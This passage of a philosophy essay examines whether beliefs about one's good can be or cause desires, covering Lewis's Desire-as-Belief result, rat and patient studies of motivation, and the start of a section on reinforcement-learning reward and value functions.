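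Alternatively, Eve may believe that a meal would do her good without believing that she has any reason to eat it. Ridge's investor, who asked why she should care about her own long-term welfare, seemed to understand what she was saying. Some people with depression say that there is no point in doing anything, and the theory fits them well. Others say that they know exactly what they have reason to do and still can't make themselves do it. A defender has to say that these people's desires are blocked. That is possible, but then the theory predicts very little about how someone with a given belief will behave.

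### Lewis's target

In *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted in 1999), the American philosopher David Lewis tried to show that one way of tying desire to belief is inconsistent with the standard theory of rational choice. The paper begins with a philosophy department choosing between two candidates. Neiss is a friend of one of the voters and is sensible and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. The voter reluctantly votes for Meane because she believes that this would be good, all things considered. Lewis's opponent says that her belief moved her against all her desires.

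Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others are cold. The voter's desire to have Neiss as a colleague is warm, since the thought of working with him pleases her. Her desire to hire the best candidate is cold, but it can move her too. Lewis's reply resembles Hume's appeal to calm passions and has the same weakness, since an opponent can attribute the vote to her belief rather than to a cold desire.

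Lewis also argues against the view that beliefs about what is good are necessarily connected with desires, so that a rational person wants something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. He thinks it makes no difference whether we describe this as a connection between two states or as one state that "occupies a double role". His argument therefore also applies to besires, if their strength as desires has to match the person's confidence in them as beliefs.

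### The result

Let A be a statement such as "Neiss gets the job", and let A* be the statement that A is good. P(A) is how probable the voter thinks A is, and V(A) is how much she wants A to be true, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Lewis's opponent says that V(A) = P(A*) for every statement A and every set of beliefs a rational person could have. On this view, if the voter is 70% confident that it would be good for Neiss to get the job, then V(A) is 0.7.

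In the version of decision theory that Lewis used, V(A) is the average value of the different ways A could come true, each weighted by its probability given A. Suppose the voter thinks there is a 70% chance that the department would be happy with Neiss, which she values at 1, and a 30% chance that it would be miserable, which she values at 0. Then V(A) is 0.7. These probabilities are already conditional on Neiss getting the job, so V(A) stays the same if she learns that he has got it.

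We can now derive a consequence, writing P(A*|A) for how probable A* is, given A:

1. Before she learns A, V(A) = P(A*).
2. When she learns A, her confidence in A* becomes P(A*|A). The opponent's equation still has to hold, so her new V(A) = P(A*|A).
3. Learning A does not change V(A).
4. So P(A*|A) = P(A*).

In other words, learning whether Neiss gets the job must not change how likely she thinks it is that his getting it would be good. Some people's beliefs satisfy this condition, but the problem is that they must still satisfy it after those people learn other things.

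Suppose the voter thinks that A and A* each have a probability of 1/2, and that neither is evidence about the other. A colleague she trusts completely then says, "Either Neiss got the job, or it would be good if he did." This rules out one of four equally likely possibilities and leaves the other three equally likely.

| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neiss gets the job, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
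| Neiss gets the job, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neiss doesn't get the job, but it would be good if he did | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neiss doesn't get the job, and it would not be good if he did | 1/4 | 0 |

A* is true in two of the three remaining possibilities, so P(A*) rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But A is also true in two of them, and A* is true in only one of those two, so P(A*|A) is still 1/2. The condition in step 4 no longer holds.

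What the colleague said is bound to be true if Neiss got the job, so the voter learns nothing from it about what things will be like in that case. She has no more reason to want his appointment than she did before. But she has become more confident that it would be good, so the opponent's equation implies that she should want it more.

### What the result assumes

Lewis gave two main versions of the argument. Hájek and Pettit explain in *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004) that his 1988 paper used Jeffrey conditioning, a rule for revising beliefs when new evidence makes something more or less probable without making it certain. Such evidence generally changes the desirability of A and the probability of A* by different amounts. In *Desire as Belief II* (1996), Lewis called that proof "needlessly complicated" and gave the simpler one that uses step 4. The colleague example follows the 1996 argument.

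The argument assumes that a rational person who learns something for certain revises her other beliefs by conditionalisation: she rules out the possibilities that conflict with what she has learnt and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. It also assumes that A* is the same statement before and after she learns something. Step 3 assumes that learning A does not change V(A), which Bradley and Stefánsson call "Invariance". They note that the 1988 argument needed this assumption only for maximally specific statements, which settle every detail of how things are.

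For the colleague's remark to cause the problem, the voter must also be unsure whether Neiss's appointment would be good and give some probability to the last possibility in the table. Lewis thought that an equation that held only when one of these conditions failed would be trivial. *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*, a 1995 paper by Horacio Arló-Costa, John Collins and Isaac Levi, reaches a similar conclusion.

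The equation can hold for one particular set of beliefs. In *The deontic logic of Desire as Belief*, Schwarz imagines a man, Frederic, whose one basic desire is for everything to be as it ought to be. How much he wants something can match his confidence that it ought to be so, but only if he has some strange beliefs. For example, Schwarz shows that if Frederic thinks several different courses of history would each be entirely as they ought to be, he must also give some probability to the claim that a certain thing both ought to happen and ought not to.

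Loosening the strict equation does not help much. Hájek and Pettit point out that P(A*|A) can be much higher or much lower than P(A*), so a rule that V(A) must always be close to P(A*), or proportional to it, also fails.

### Replies that change the equation

The simplest way to avoid the result is to say that V(A) equals P(A*|A), as the philosopher Huw Price proposed. The strength of the voter's desire for Neiss to get the job should then equal the probability she gives to its being good if he does. That probability is 1/2 both before and after her colleague speaks, so there is no conflict.

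Lewis agreed that Price's equation was consistent but thought it expressed a different view. According to Campbell (2017, *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*), Lewis argued that the equation can be rewritten as V(A) = P(G|A), where G says that something objectively good happens. Rational people with the same beliefs would then all want the same things. Lewis called this "a form of anti-Humeanism, sure enough, but not the right form".

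A prudential version would replace G with "my life goes well". A perfectly prudent shopper would then want to go shopping exactly as much as she expects her life to go well if she does. The equation describes her accurately but doesn't explain why she is like this. Humeans and their opponents would predict the same choices but explain them differently. A Humean will say that she has one basic desire, for her life to go well, and that her beliefs direct it. An opponent will say that she has only beliefs about her own good and that these beliefs move her by themselves.

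Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, thinks that desire should match expected goodness rather than the probability that something is good. Suppose the voter is certain that Neiss's appointment would be good but doesn't know how good. If she thinks it equally likely to have a goodness of 2 or 10, its expected goodness is 6. On Lewis's version of his opponent's view, because she is certain it would be good, she should want it as much as it is possible to want anything, which is absurd if it might be only slightly good. Broome argues that Humeans and their opponents should both accept his view, and that neither side needs the equation that Lewis refuted.

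Gregory can use a similar distinction. Someone may be certain that she has a reason to tidy her desk but think the reason is very weak. If the strength of her desire depends on how strong she thinks the reason is, it need not match her confidence that she has a reason.

Broome says that his view is consistent with decision theory, but Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, shows that the view and three other reasonable conditions can all be true only in trivial cases. Anyone who adopts Broome's view therefore has to give up one of those conditions.

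### Replies that reject the fixed value

*David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* (1997), by Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek, proves a stronger version of Lewis's 1996 result but also offers ways to avoid it. One is to adopt a version of causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would cause and ignores what it is merely evidence for.

This can affect step 3. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that she will have a headache tonight, and an aspirin will do her good only if she has a headache. If she learns that she will take an aspirin, her confidence that she will have a headache will rise to, say, 90%. On the causal theory, the value of taking the aspirin rises from 0.1 to 0.9. On the theory Lewis used, its value was 0.9 all along, because the calculation already assumed that she would take it.

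Lewis was a causal decision theorist, but Hájek and Pettit explain that he used causal decision theory to choose actions and thought that evidential decision theory measured how desirable it would be for something to be true. Winning a million dollars, for example, is highly desirable even if a person can do nothing to bring it about. Lewis's argument can also be rebuilt in some versions of causal decision theory.

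Byrne and Hájek also suggest that the result may apply only to "hyper-idealised" agents. A real shopper doesn't have an exact probability for every statement or revise all her beliefs perfectly, so her judgement might still be her desire. But most internalists say that judgement and motivation go together in *rational* people. It would be odd for them to defend this claim by saying that perfectly rational people could not meet this standard.

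Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance itself, arguing that it conflicts with the standard formulation of the decision theory Lewis used. In that formulation, a statement's desirability measures how welcome it would be as news, so a statement that is certain to be true has a desirability of zero. Once the voter is certain that Neiss has got the job, hearing it again should have no value for her, so V(A) can change when she learns A.

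The point fits one ordinary use of the word "desire". Lauria and Deonna describe a common assumption, which they call the "death of desire" principle, that people cannot desire what they think is already the case. Someone who has just eaten a large dinner may be very glad that she has eaten, but we wouldn't usually say that she still wants to have eaten. Invariance looks much more plausible, however, if V measures how glad she is to have eaten, or how good she thinks it is. Lewis relied on Invariance, and Stefánsson notes in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* that the decision theorists Richard Jeffrey and James Joyce both accepted a claim that implies it.

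The simple equation fails even if we give up Invariance. Bradley and Stefánsson use a further counterexample to reject every version with only two levels of goodness. They also show that versions with many levels, including Broome's, are consistent with decision theory, as long as the content of statements like A* is not fixed.

### Replies about what "good" means

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but reject his assumption that A* is one fixed statement. The word "here" refers to different places depending on who uses it and when. If "good" similarly depends on the speaker's state of mind, the voter's words "it would be good if Neiss got the job" may express a different statement after she has heard from her colleague. The equation can then hold before and after she hears from her colleague, with a different A* each time.

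Lewis had anticipated this, and thought that if we could choose a new A* for each state of mind, almost any desire could be matched with some belief. No opponent of Hume, he thought, should celebrate "such an easy victory". Hájek and Pettit answer that some serious theories specify how A* changes. One is subjectivism, on which "that would be good" means "I approve of that". On another, the right action for a person is the one with the best expected results by her own lights, so the meaning of "right", as applied to her options, changes whenever her beliefs about the likely results change.

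Prudential judgements do not automatically avoid Lewis's result, even though what is good for the shopper may not be good for anyone else. Lewis's argument concerns a single person whose beliefs change, and, as Campbell points out, Lewis already allowed A* to vary from one person to another. To avoid the result, the statement has to vary with what the shopper believes, and "hunger would be bad for me" does not seem to do that. If she learns something new about hunger, she may change her mind about whether it would be bad for her, but she is still thinking about the same question.

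A judgement about what she prudentially ought to do is a better candidate. If she means that going to the shop is her best option given what she now believes, the statement changes when her beliefs change. This is also the kind of prudential judgement for which internalism seemed most plausible. But a judgement about what would really be best for her, whatever she believes, is not of this kind.

Campbell accepts Invariance but objects to Lewis's 1996 treatment of A and A* as independent statements that can be drawn as overlapping regions of a diagram. He argues that if the opponent's equation is true, the probability of A* must equal the probability that something good happens, given A. P(A*) is then really a conditional probability, and learning "A or A*" cannot make it differ from P(A*|A).

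This shows that the opponent should not accept Lewis's diagram, but it leaves open whether any statement could behave as Campbell requires. In earlier work on statements of the form "if A, then B", Lewis argued that there is no systematic way to find a statement whose probability always equals a given conditional probability. Campbell acknowledges that Lewis could use this against him, but says that this would be a different argument from the one in *Desire as Belief* and that the earlier results are controversial. His reply therefore makes the opponent's view depend on another unresolved dispute.

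### Judgements that cause desires

None of this counts against the view that a judgement can cause a desire. Lewis's result concerns the claim that every rational person's desires exactly match her beliefs about what is good, whatever she learns. Causes need not match their effects in this way. Pressing a doorbell makes it ring, but pressing it twice as hard doesn't make it ring twice as loudly, and pressing it may do nothing if the battery is flat.

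Suppose the carefree shopper becomes 90% confident that going hungry tomorrow would be bad for her, and this makes her want to avoid it. The desire may be weak because she is cheerful and finds hunger hard to imagine. An hour later, she may read that occasional fasting is healthy and become less confident that hunger would be bad for her, but want to avoid it just as much because she is now thinking about dinner. Her judgement caused her desire, but the strength of the desire does not equal her confidence at either time, so her case does not fit the equation that Lewis refuted.

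Smith's view of rational people avoids Lewis's problem for the same reason, as long as he requires only that certain beliefs bring certain desires with them. If he added that the strength of a rational person's desire must always equal her confidence that its object is good, he would face the problem again, even if he took the belief and the desire to be separate states, one causing the other.

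## What animals and patients show about valuing and acting

If judgements can cause desires, we should be able to find cases where one does. That requires separating what someone believes about an action from how much she wants its result. This is difficult with people, but psychologists can do it with rats. Rats presumably make no judgements about their own good, but they do learn which actions bring food. Neurologists have also described patients in whom an injury seems to have separated knowing what to do from wanting to do it.

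### Outcome devaluation

In an outcome-devaluation experiment, a rat first learns that pressing a lever gives it food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making the rat ill after it eats some. Finally, the rat goes back to the lever, which no longer produces food, so the rat can't learn from pressing it that it now leads to something unpleasant. If the rat still presses less, it must be combining two things it learned separately: that the lever gives this food, and that the food is no longer worth having.

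*Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism* describes a version of the test with mice. Each mouse had unlimited access for an hour to either the pellets it had worked for or ordinary grain, then spent five minutes with a lever that produced nothing. The next day, it got the other food before the lever test. Since the mice could eat their fill on both days, a difference in pressing would reflect the value of the pellets, not general hunger.

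In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats had learned to press one lever for one food and a second lever for another. After filling up on one food, they pressed the lever that used to produce it less than the other lever. All three groups did this, regardless of drug treatment.

This looks like the Humean picture of a desire and a means-end belief. When the food loses value, the rat presses the lever less, although what it knows about the lever stays the same. So in rats, something other than the means-end belief can vary independently of that belief. But the rat's new attitude to the food might be more like the shopper's judgement that hunger would be bad for her than like a desire.

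After long training, rats often press a lever as much for devalued food as for food they still like. Psychologists call this a habit. Such a rat no longer seems to press for the sake of the food, so we can learn little from its behaviour about acting for an end.

### Rats that had to eat the food again

In the early 1990s, the psychologist Bernard Balleine found that hungrier rats often don't press a lever more for food. As *Animal emotion* explains, he trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for either high-protein pellets or a carbohydrate solution, both new to them. He then deprived some of the rats of food and tested them without any reward. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others. But rats that had already tried one of the foods while hungry did change how much they pressed, in line with the food's new value.

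Rats that learn to press a lever for food pellets while hungry also do not slow down when they are full, unless they have eaten the pellets while full before. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995) replicated this effect and found that its size depended on how much training the rats had. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes hungry rats that learned to work for pellets with one action and for sugar water with another. When the experimenters made them thirsty instead, the rats worked harder for the sugar water only if they had drunk it while thirsty before.

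Balleine and his colleague Anthony Dickinson called this "incentive learning". In *Motivational control of goal directed action* (1994), they argued that an animal has to learn what an outcome is worth in a particular state by experiencing it in that state. They had also found that rats that had been sick once after eating sugar kept pressing a lever for it, and pressed less only after tasting it again.

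These results challenge the view that a need and a means-end belief are always enough to explain an action. If hunger is a desire for food, Balleine's hungry rats had that desire and knew what the lever did, but did not press it more. One explanation is that they had not learned that these pellets were especially good to eat when hungry. *On the origin of the reward function* interprets the findings in roughly this way, as evidence that animals learn in which states an outcome is desirable. A Humean can accept this, since the rats would then have lacked a means-end belief.

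Another explanation is that eating the pellets gave the rats a new desire for them. Sinhababu could accept this too, because his theory restricts only how reasoning can produce desires. In either case, the rats were hungry before the pellets became more valuable to them, so the experiment is not a counterexample to the priority claim. But it shows that a general need is not automatically directed at everything that would serve it. A Humean who explains Ruth's new concern for her health by a general wish for her life to go well should also explain how that wish came to be directed at her health.

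### The salt experiment

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, seem to have found the opposite. They taught twelve rats that when one metal lever came out of the wall with a particular sound, a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea would follow through a tube into the mouth. The rats gaped in disgust at the salt water. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar water, and a third lever signalled nothing. The rats didn't have to press anything. They soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall when the salt lever appeared.

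After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe sodium shortage, which the rats had never experienced. The next day, the levers came out but no salt or sugar followed. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any previous day. The sugar lever was no more attractive than before, and the rats still ignored the third lever almost completely.

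None of the rats had yet tasted the salt in this new state. When they tasted it later that day, they mostly reacted as if they liked it. Once their sodium levels had returned to normal, the lever lost much of its attraction, even though they had not tasted the very salty water again.

Robinson and Berridge explain this with an equation for how strongly a cue attracts an animal. Leaving out a term for events further in the future, it is roughly:

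pull = *r* + log *κ*

Here *r* is the value the animal has learned to associate with the cue, and *κ* (kappa) represents its current bodily state. If that state is the same as during training, *κ* is 1 and log *κ* is 0, so the pull equals the learned value. Suppose the learned value of the salt lever is −2. If a sodium shortage raises log *κ* to 5, the pull becomes +3 the next time the lever appears, without any new learning. But *κ* has to be specific to salt, or the other levers would have become more attractive too. The equation describes the change but does not explain how the rat's brain matched a lack of sodium to the memory of a salty taste.

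As *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* points out, the two results seem to conflict. The salt-deprived rats acted as if they knew that salt would now be good, while the thirsty rats acted as if they did not know that sugar water would be. Robinson and Berridge answer that their rats were reacting to a cue, whereas rats in the other experiments had to choose an action for its result. Dickinson and Balleine had already proposed that an animal's bodily state directly affects how strongly cues attract it, but affects the value of an action's outcome only after experience. Earlier work that Robinson and Berridge cite does not fit this division perfectly, because salt-deprived rats immediately pressed more on a lever that had given them salt, though that lever was also a cue for salt.

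The salt experiment is consistent with the priority claim. The rats had never wanted this salt, but the injections gave them an appetite for salt before the lever appeared. This was an unmotivated desire, in Nagel's sense, and no judgement produced it. The experiment does support the separate-component claim, because what the rats had learned about the lever stayed the same while their attitude to it reversed. It also refutes the idea that animals want only what they have enjoyed before.

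Both groups of rats responded to a state they were already in, but the shopper may go shopping after a large lunch because of a hunger she will not feel until tomorrow. The smell of bread might draw her into a bakery as the lever drew the rats. But planning tomorrow's supper is more like pressing a lever to get its result, which the rats apparently did only if they remembered what the food had been like when they needed it.

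### Desires as rewards

Some philosophers think we can find out what desires are by studying the brain system behind this kind of learning. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's reward theory is about intrinsic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake. On this theory, to desire something intrinsically is to "constitute" it as a reward, where a reward is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) explains the theory and then amends it.

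The brain's reward system compares the reward an animal gets with the reward it expected. If it expected 2 and got 5, the difference of +3 acts as a learning signal that makes the animal more likely to repeat what it just did. Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer. He takes a matching step backwards, and his partner smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, he wanted the smile or something it signified, such as his partner's approval.

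The desire is a lasting feature of how the brain is organised, so that thinking of or perceiving a certain thing would help to produce the signal. It is not the signal itself, since people have desires while they are asleep. The reward theory gives a better answer than the dispositional theory to an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which a man turns on every radio he sees but gets no pleasure from it and sees no reason to do it. The dispositional theory implies that he wants the radios on, but the reward theory does not, as long as turning them on isn't a reward for him.

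On this theory, before noon the carefree shopper probably already wanted to avoid hunger, even if she had never thought about tomorrow, because eating when hungry had long been a reward for her and hunger had been unpleasant. The priority claim would then be true of her. Ruth is harder to classify because we would have to know whether the thought of staying healthy would have activated her reward system before her blood test, and what she said and did at the time might not reveal this.

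Pober thinks that Arpaly and Schroeder have identified desires with the wrong part of the reward system. In his example, Marge has never eaten frogs' legs and finds the idea disgusting. She tries some to avoid upsetting her host and loves them. If her brain was already organised to treat that taste as a reward, their theory seems to imply that she wanted it even while the idea disgusted her. Pober identifies desires with the system's expectation that something will be rewarding, so on his view Marge acquired the desire when her expectations changed.

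The amendment makes the priority claim easier to challenge. Expectations can change quickly, and if hearing a friend praise frogs' legs could change Marge's expectation, perhaps reasoning about her own good could too. But these expectations are low-level and may not change with a person's considered beliefs. For instance, the reward systems of people with addictions consistently predict more reward from the drug than it delivers. Pober also notes that scientists have questioned whether the brain structures Schroeder identified compute reward at all.

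### Schroeder's case against desires as beliefs

Schroeder also uses the reward system to argue against theories on which desires are beliefs. In his chapter of Lauria and Deonna's book, he mainly argues against Scanlon, who thinks that judgements about reasons are what move people whenever they act intentionally. Schroeder traces the causes of bodily movement back from the spinal cord into the brain. Suppose a professor finds a new book in her office. Seeing it prepares several movements, such as reaching for it or saying "book". The basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, hold all of these back by default and release one when signals from perception and thought combine with dopamine, a chemical that the reward system supplies. If a new book is a reward for her, she reaches for it.

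Action therefore seems to need something besides perception or thought. Scanlon could reply that the reward system is not essential. Schroeder answers that thoughts can produce movement without its guidance in only two ways, neither of which resembles ordinary action. A prepared movement may break through despite the basal ganglia, as the tics of Tourette syndrome seem to, but people with Tourette's often feel that their tics are not their own. Or a thought may trigger a movement through connections built by long practice, which is how habits work.

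He supports the point about habits with an experiment in which people learned by trial and error whether an image predicted rain or sunshine. People with amnesia improved almost as quickly as healthy people, though they could not remember doing the task. People with Parkinson's disease, who lack a normal supply of dopamine, remembered it well but did little better than chance.

Alternatively, Scanlon could say that activity in the reward system *is* a judgement about reasons. Parkinson's disease makes this hard to believe. The disease kills the cells that supply dopamine, and as it gets worse, people find it harder to start an action or to change what they are doing, until in the most extreme cases they are paralysed. But they don't change what they say about their reasons. If activity in the reward system were a judgement about reasons, a paralysed woman who said she had every reason to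 get up would be wrong about what she thought.

On a compromise view, a thought counts as a sincere judgement about reasons only if it is suitably connected to the reward system. This is much like saying that the carefree shopper's unmotivated twin only repeats the words. Schroeder objects that Parkinson's disease does not seem to make people insincere. He adds that the look of a painting or the taste of a mango can activate the reward system without any thought about reasons, so judgements about reasons are not the only source of motivation.

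The argument is strong against the view that judgements about reasons move people by themselves. It is less complete for aversions like the shopper's, because scientists have not clearly identified the output of the system that responds to punishment. Schroeder calls his conclusions tentative.

Gregory's chapter in the same book suggests a reply, though he does not discuss Schroeder. He compares desires with beer, which has the power to make people drunk but does not always do so. Similarly, a paralysed patient's belief that she has reason to get up may, like Eve's belief about eating, still be a desire that has lost its usual effect. It is natural to say that she wants to get up. But her belief would then move her only in combination with something else, and Gregory would have to explain why this additional element is not part of wanting something.

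Someone who thinks judgements cause desires has an easier reply. The American philosopher Joshua May, for example, argues that a belief about what one ought to do can produce a desire that does not serve any earlier one. He can accept Schroeder's whole account of how the brain produces movement. Even if every action requires dopamine, the shopper's judgement may have activated her reward system.

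To resist this, Schroeder would have to appeal to an earlier stage, in which part of the frontal cortex activates the reward system in response to some thoughts but not others. If the thought of hunger activates the reward system only because the shopper already had a tendency to respond this way, then on his theory she already had the desire. But he describes these tendencies as "fairly stable, though not immutable", and his account leaves open whether reasoning can change them.

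### Patients who lose initiative

Parkinson's disease affects both movement and motivation, so it is hard to tell which has failed. Auto-activation deficit, which can follow damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain, is more revealing. Patients may sit for hours doing nothing, but will carry out a task if someone asks them to. Schroeder mentions people with a different brain injury who temporarily stopped moving and later said they had felt no impulse to act or even think. One of them said she had not spoken because she "had nothing to say."

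In *Disconnecting force from money* (2008), Liane Schmidt and colleagues tested thirteen patients with auto-activation deficit. When told how hard to squeeze a handgrip, these patients did as well as a comparison group with Parkinson's disease. When both groups could win more money by squeezing harder, only the comparison group squeezed harder for larger sums. The patients with auto-activation deficit still showed the same small changes in sweating in response to the money, which is a sign of an emotional reaction.

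If these patients thought that winning more would be better for them, this prudential judgement did not make them squeeze harder. But they may still have wanted the money, because on Sinhababu's theory desires cause feelings as well as motivation, and the patients' emotional reactions seemed normal. The injury may only have stopped the desire from producing effort. In that case they would be like Eve, the listless woman in the thought experiment, if depression had stopped her desire to see her sister from moving her. A Humean could not then use them as an example of judgement without desire.

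Experiments on apathy suggest that people can lose motivation in more than one way. Campbell Le Heron and colleagues (2018) offered people with Parkinson's disease rewards of different sizes for squeezing with different amounts of force. Apathetic patients turned down more offers than the others, mainly those with small rewards. Dopamine medication instead made patients more willing to work hard for large rewards. The apathetic patients seem to have wanted the small rewards less, but they may also have judged that a small reward was not worth the effort. Refusing an offer is evidence of either.

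### Damage to the frontal lobes

The best-known cases against internalism concern moral judgement. In 2003, the philosopher Adina Roskies pointed to people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Some had been responsible adults but became unreliable and inconsiderate after the injury. They could still give sensible answers in tests of moral reasoning, but they often failed to act accordingly, and they lacked the usual skin response to emotionally charged pictures. Roskies concluded that they made moral judgements without being motivated by them.

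Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied in 2008 that such tests ask about hypothetical situations. A man who can say what someone in a story should do may not think, when the moment comes, that he himself should do it. If so, his judgement has failed along with his motivation. Evidence from Michael Koenigs and colleagues in 2007 also suggests that these patients' moral judgements are not entirely normal, since the patients were unusually willing to approve of directly harming one person to save several others. And a patient who shows no skin response may still have motivation too weak to affect what he does.

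Age at injury may also matter. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered frontal brain damage before they were sixteen months old. They behaved badly and, unlike most people injured as adults, also reasoned poorly about moral questions. This fits the version of internalism on which people need some motivation to learn what moral words mean but can lose that motivation later. But two patients are very little evidence, and early brain damage can interfere with learning in many other ways.

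Another experiment with such patients, a gambling task, comes closer to testing prudence. People choose cards from several decks, some of which offer large wins but lose money overall. Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported in 1997 that some patients with ventromedial damage could say which decks were bad but kept choosing from them. Kennett and Fine's reply works less well here, because these patients were judging their own choices as they made them. But internalism requires only some reluctance, and a patient who takes a card from a bad deck may feel that reluctance but be more strongly tempted by the chance of a large win.

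### Imagining one's own future

Nagel would say that someone who neglects her future has not fully recognised that it is as real as the present. Psychologists have tested a similar idea by asking people to imagine their futures in detail before choosing between a smaller reward now and a larger one later.

Most people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. A common formula for the reward's present value is *V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*), where *A* is the amount, *D* is the delay, and *k* measures how steeply the person discounts later rewards. For someone whose *k* is 0.05 per day, £100 in 30 days is worth £40 today, so she would rather have £50 now. If imagining a dinner with friends next month reduces her *k* to 0.025, the later £100 is worth about £57 today and she will wait for it.

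In *Promoting farsighted decisions via episodic future thinking* (2022), Sarah Rösch and colleagues combined 174 results from 48 articles. On average, imagining future events made people more willing to choose the later reward, with a medium-sized effect of about 0.44 standard deviations. The effect remained after the researchers corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. It was larger when the imagined events were more vivid, pleasant, or related to the later reward.

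These are mostly prudential choices, and the results are what Sinhababu would predict. The participants already wanted money or good health, and a vivid image of the future made that desire more forceful, as photographs of a beach did for the man with no pension. Nagel could say that imagining the future helped the participants see it as real. But this doesn't explain why imagining pleasant events had more effect, since someone who imagines a miserable evening next month sees her future as just as real.

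The experiments do not show that anyone acquired a new desire. They are more relevant to Shemmer's mountaineer, who accepts that he might end up in a wheelchair and jumps anyway. If imagining life in the wheelchair made him more careful without changing what he thought would be best for him, some of his recklessness came from failing to imagine that life rather than from misjudging what was best for him.

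### Whether the brain represents goals

These experiments mostly assume that people and rats have goals, and test what gives those goals their force. The neuroscientist Amitai Shenhav suspects that the brain may not represent goals explicitly. Hadi (2026), in *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)*, describes a talk in which Shenhav proposed that people anticipate how possible outcomes would feel and adjust their actions to approach the better ones and avoid the worse ones. On this view, an observer could describe a woman as trying to finish her work on time even if nothing in her brain represents that goal.

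Shenhav's group uses the term "affective cliff" for the strong bad feeling that stops people from doing certain things. Someone listening to a lecture rarely thinks about walking out. If her phone buzzes and she considers leaving, she immediately feels that it would be terrible, so she stays. In a study by one of Shenhav's students, people listed their goals for the next day and how they would feel about achieving or not achieving each one. How bad they expected to feel about failing was a better predictor of what they pursued than how good they expected to feel about succeeding. The shopper, who wants to avoid hunger and does not look forward to the supermarket, fits this pattern.

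If Shenhav is right, the presence claim may still be true, since the shopper does want to avoid hunger. But her desire would be a description of how her expectations about feelings guide her, not a stored goal that sends her to the shop. Rosa Cao asked whether the goal could simply be described as maximising good feeling, and Shenhav agreed that in one sense it could. A Humean might call this a single, very general desire that the shopper had all along. An opponent could point out that expecting hunger to feel bad is a belief about the future. The hypothesis doesn't settle which of them is right, because it assumes that people move towards what they expect to feel better.

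Shenhav expects the same representation of an outcome to guide both automatic reactions to cues and deliberate choices, but the rat experiments seem to contradict this. A lack of sodium immediately changed how rats reacted to the salt lever, while hunger changed how much they pressed for food only after they had eaten that food while hungry. Shenhav would have to explain why rats could anticipate the new feeling in the first case but not in the second.

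### What lesions and rats cannot settle

Smith's argument that anyone with a goal has a desire depends on what it means to have a goal, so no discovery about the brain could refute it directly. Even if the shopper's brain contains no representation of her goal, she is still disposed to avoid hunger, and that is all Smith requires. Such discoveries could more easily count against Sinhababu's theory, because he defends it as a claim about human psychology.

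Schroeder argues that a philosophical theory becomes testable when its defenders make several claims about what a mental state does. Suppose Scanlon holds that judgements about reasons cause actions, that people can be conscious of them and remember them, and that they do not normally cause pleasure. Neuroscientists might find nothing in the brain that fits all of these claims. But a defender could give up one of them, and neuroscientific evidence cannot settle which features a state must have to be a judgement. Similarly, a brain scan may show that a patient with frontal damage lacks a certain emotional response, but it cannot show whether someone without that response can really judge that lying is wrong.

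Arpaly and Schroeder avoid some of these disputes by treating desire as a natural kind, as chemists treat water. They start with what desires typically do and leave scientists to find out what produces those effects. As Pober explains, some philosophers who use this method think science should drop a term that turns out to cover two different kinds, as "jade" covers two minerals. The rat experiments suggest that "desire" could be such a term, because the pull of a cue and the value of an action's outcome seem to follow different rules. The priority claim might therefore be true of only one of them.

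Even if desire is a single kind, these methods are poorly suited to testing the priority claim, which is about whether a desire came before a judgement. Experiments on rats can show that a change in value came before a change in behaviour, but rats presumably never judge that food will be good for them tomorrow. Patients do make such judgements, but studying their injuries shows only what their actions depend on now. If damage to the shopper's basal ganglia would have kept her at home, then she needed them to go out, but we still don't know whether before noon she wanted to avoid hunger.

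## Where desire appears in the mathematics of artificial agents

Engineers can write down an artificial agent's rule for choosing actions and check whether any part of it could change while what the agent has learned about the world stays the same. The separate-component claim requires that a desire be able to change in this way. Whether the rule has such a part depends on the agent's design.

### Reward, value and policy

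In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, its situation changes, and it receives a number, the reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. Engineers often write a policy as *π*(*a*|*s*), the probability that the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*. Training is meant to produce a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. The usual measure, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, is the return:

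*G* = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor *γ* (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. With *γ* at 0.99, a reward of 1 adds about 0.86 to the return if it comes in 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes in 17. If *γ* is 0, only the immediate reward counts. A robot with this setting might correctly predict that its battery will be flat tomorrow and still not go to the charger today.

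A value function is a stored estimate of the return. *V*(*s*) estimates the return from situation *s* if the agent follows its policy, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates the return if it takes action *a* first. After each step, the agent corrects its estimate:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *η*[*r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

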